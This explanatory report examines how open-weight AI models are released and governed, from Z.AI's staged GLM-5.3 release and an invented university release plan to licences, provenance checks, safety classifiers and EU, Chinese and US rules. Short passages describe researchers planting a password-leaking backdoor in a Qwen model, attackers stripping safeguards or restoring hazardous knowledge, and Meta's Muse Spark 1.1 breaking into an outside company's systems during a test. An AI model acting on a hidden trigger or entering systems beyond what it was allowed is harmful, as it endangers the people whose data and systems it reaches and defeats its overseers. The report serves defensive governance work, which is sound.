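Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, and Z.AI then gave wider access through its own servers. The company published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

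The model's hacking ability was good reason for caution. Its information page, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 78.0 for the closed model Claude Fable 5. Both GLM versions share a base model, so the whole gain came from later training. Z.AI calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Some of the growth therefore came from a training choice that another developer could make differently.

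Z.AI used the delay partly to help defenders. It published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and offered to scan code for the maintainers of such projects. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

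Two weeks is long enough for partners to test a model and for some maintainers to fix their code, but too short for many hospitals and banks to install the fixes. GLM 5.3's attacks on unpatched versions of Firefox, described earlier, show what can happen before users install a fix. Z.AI also published little evidence for its decision. In September the model's page listed many capability scores but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

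Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously delayed the release of open weights publicly for safety reasons. Concordia AI later wrote the zone framework with Z.AI, and it uses Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as its example of staged release. An example from a developer that hadn't co-written the framework would be more convincing.

The licence lets anyone run or fine-tune the model and sell products based on it, but it has one unusual safeguard. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company must pass a security review by Z.AI before selling access to the model itself if its group earns more than $10 billion in twelve months. This condition covers the largest cloud companies, from which many users will have to rent computers because the model has 753 billion parameters. It exempts smaller hosts, and it means the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's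 definition of open source.

### From test results to a release choice

Suppose that the university's 8-billion-parameter model produces the following results, all invented.

| Test | Result | Limit set beforehand | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, after experts fine-tune a copy | 44%, against 47% for the best altered rival, on 1,200 questions | No more than 3 points better than the rival | Green |
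| Invented private records | Completes 0 of 1,000 | 0 | Green |
| Medical errors after harmless fine-tuning | Up 1.2 points | 2 points | Green |
| Direct requests for scam letters | Helps with 13 of 500 | 15 | Green |
| Scam letters from a copy without refusals | Native speakers find 58% convincing, against 31% for the best altered rival | No more than 10 points better than the rival | Yellow |

For biology, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse than the rival to 1 point better, all within the limit. For scam letters, based on 200 letters from each model, the interval runs from 18 to 36 points better. As the university expected, the model's main added risk is fraud.

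Never releasing the weights would defeat the purpose of the project, but the university can wait until the country is better prepared. It could reasonably host the model for three months, give banks and broadcasters sample letters and a publication date, and release the weights once the banks have added their extra checks. It should also set a deadline for publicly reviewing the decision, so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

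Waiting has a cost, because courts and hospitals with confidential documents can't send them to the university's server. The university could give them the weights early under contract, but a single leak would publish the model. If each of $k$ organisations has a chance $q$ of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q$ at 2%, the risk is about 6% for three organisations and 33% for twenty. A controlled download for many users is therefore close to a slow public release, and the university should limit it to the two or three partners that need it most.

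Several kinds of evidence would change the plan:

- The national institute finds a better way to alter the model, and the new copy beats its biology rivals by more than 3 points. The university should then keep the weights private and filter and train again.
- Another developer publishes a model that writes the language just as well. Further delay would protect almost nobody, so the university can release its weights at once.
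- A trial shows that the banks' new checks miss most of the sample scams. The university should extend the hosted period while the banks improve them.
- The source log reveals planted documents in the training data. The university should remove the documents and retrain.

### What to publish with the weights

People who download the model need to know what it can do, what it should not do and what they may legally do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, analyses 500 model cards, the information pages that accompany models on Hugging Face. It argues that a developer needs three documents that work together: a model card, an acceptable use policy and a licence.

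The university's card should give the scores of both the original model and its altered copies, the rival models, the date of the comparison and the languages tested. It should also name the training datasets. Filling in the Hugging Face field for these takes minutes, but only 7.1% of models on the site have it filled in, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026).

The acceptable use policy is more awkward, because an open-source licence can't forbid harmful uses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) says that licences that do forbid them, such as BLOOM's, express ethical commitments but aren't enough on their own to control harm. It also notes that these licences don't meet the licensing requirement for recognition as a digital public good. A public laboratory that wants that recognition could choose an ordinary open-source licence and publish its list of unacceptable uses as guidance.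 It would give up a possible legal claim against people who misuse the model, but it could never identify most of them.

Users also need to know that they have the right file. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports their advice to "establish provenance before behavior" by checking the developer's digital signature before testing the model. Tests alone can miss a backdoor. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used public data and a rented chip to plant one in a small Qwen model, which then leaked a project's passwords when triggered. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that organisations record an unsigned model as an open risk.

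A signature stops being valid once somebody compresses the model. Many people run quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller machine. In September, Hugging Face listed 37 quantised versions of GLM-5.3 and only three fine-tuned ones. The university should therefore make and sign the common compressed versions itself. It should also use a file format that contains only numbers, because files in the older Pickle format can run hidden code when someone opens them.

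The last item is a separate safety classifier, a model that checks requests and answers. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into one, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a written policy, so a hospital could allow questions about overdoses that a school would block, without retraining anything. Classifiers also help with new threats, since an operator can update one much faster than a developer can retrain the main model and persuade people to download the new version.

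Tse and colleagues say that such classifiers prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give honest developers a starting point. They do nothing against someone who leaves them out. They are also a burden for small institutions to run, because even the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the university's model. The university might train a much smaller classifier on its own fraud requests, and should report how well it works in the national language.

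### Following the copies

After release, the university can learn about misuse only indirectly. It can study how people use its own hosted service, since those who download the model may try many of the same things. It can also watch for altered versions on public platforms and give users an address for reporting incidents. Tse and colleagues suggest sharing early warnings with other developers, which would help a small laboratory that sees few incidents itself.

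When someone reports a serious flaw, the university should correct the model, publish a signed new version and explain who needs it. The explanation may also help attackers, since old copies still have the flaw. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that adversaries may act on the same information as defenders. The university could tell hospitals and other known users a few days before the public announcement, and contact people whose own versions are based on the faulty one. It should keep the old version available to researchers on request so they can repeat earlier experiments.

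Investigators can look for those versions by checking for a watermark, a hidden pattern the developer puts in the weights, or by comparing the weights with those of known models. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* applies two tracing methods, one comparing weights and the other behaviour, to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which are built on Alibaba's Qwen. Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat tracing with some effort. It works best for finding careless or honest developers who forgot to name the original, and it can't find a copy used in private.

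Labels are an even weaker guide. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2025. They started from 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants, counting each fine-tuning, merger or compression as one step. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction after $h$ steps roughly followed

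$$R(h) = 2^{-h/1.31}.$$

By this formula, about 59% still show one after a single step, 20% after three and 2% after seven.

The researchers also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which restrictions apply to a model. They call the point at which this is possible for fewer than 20% of models the "governance horizon", and they put it at seven steps. That figure understates the problem, because an outsider could identify the restrictions for only 38% of models after the first step, and the early steps contain the most models.

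Licence restrictions last better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues made a similar measurement for Python packages and found that restrictions weakened over the first two steps, then levelled off. A program lists the packages it depends on in a machine-readable form, but a fine-tuned model works without naming its parent, so its maker has to remember to repeat the restriction.

Platforms could require more. Xu and colleagues simulated a platform that filled in missing licences by copying them from a model's ancestors. Enforcing this for half of the unlabelled models didn't move the horizon, because many have no ancestor with a clear licence. When the platform instead made every developer declare a licence, and treated models without known terms as restricted, the horizon moved to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%. However, the simulation counts any declaration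 as an answer, and a developer in a hurry may declare the wrong licence. *Don't Trust the Label* traced 87,639 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 37.5% lost at least one kind of licence term along the way.

Even perfect labels would mostly help honest users, such as a company checking whether it may use a model for medical advice. To stop dishonest users, a platform has to remove dangerous models, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to find models that break their rules. The university can help by reporting altered copies of its own model that people advertise for fraud.

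### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives open-source developers a partial exemption. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information about the model to companies that build on it. Neither duty applies if the provider uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, the document AIAL graded for Apertus.

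The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Whatever the licence, providers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from intruders. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code notes that open weights are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings.

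If the university trains on 550 billion tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{22}.$$

That is almost 400 times lower than the level for systemic risk, and also below $10^{23}$, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The university may therefore have no duties under these rules, but it already has the information for the summary and should publish the summary anyway.

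Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. According to Tse and colleagues, this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the rough test in the Commission's guidelines, the modification must have used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This test works for finding large new models, and it sensibly excludes a hospital that fine-tunes the university's model, which will use far less computing than that. But it also misses small, dangerous changes, such as when an attacker fine-tunes a copy to restore hazardous knowledge. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when such a change leads to harm.

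In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is guidance rather than a statute, on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had already seen growing worry about the abuse of open-source models in the committee's work a year earlier. A developer that wants to follow this advice and keep an open-source licence can put the prohibited uses in a separate policy, as suggested above.

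The United States has a voluntary government review of highly capable models, and little about it is public. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the Georgetown lecturer Mark MacCarthy (2026) writes that the review apparently leaves out models with open weights. He blames a successful industry campaign against a ban on Chinese models. He thinks the industry was right to oppose the ban but wrong to win an exemption from review. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which broke into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the reported rule, that would exempt the newer model from a review that the older one would face, even though faults are harder to correct once the weights are public.

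MacCarthy rejects the objection that reviews are pointless because people can remove an open model's safeguards. He argues that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. A stronger reply is that reviewers can test a copy without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the release by the result.

He also wants the government to ban models that fail, and argues that a ban would have some effect because most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach those companies. This is plausible for a model that needs dozens of chips, but much less plausible for one that fits on a laptop and that people have already copied. MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers are the real gap and hopes to close it through cooperation with China, using access to the American market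 as leverage. A review before release would avoid much of this problem, because at that point only the developer has the weights.
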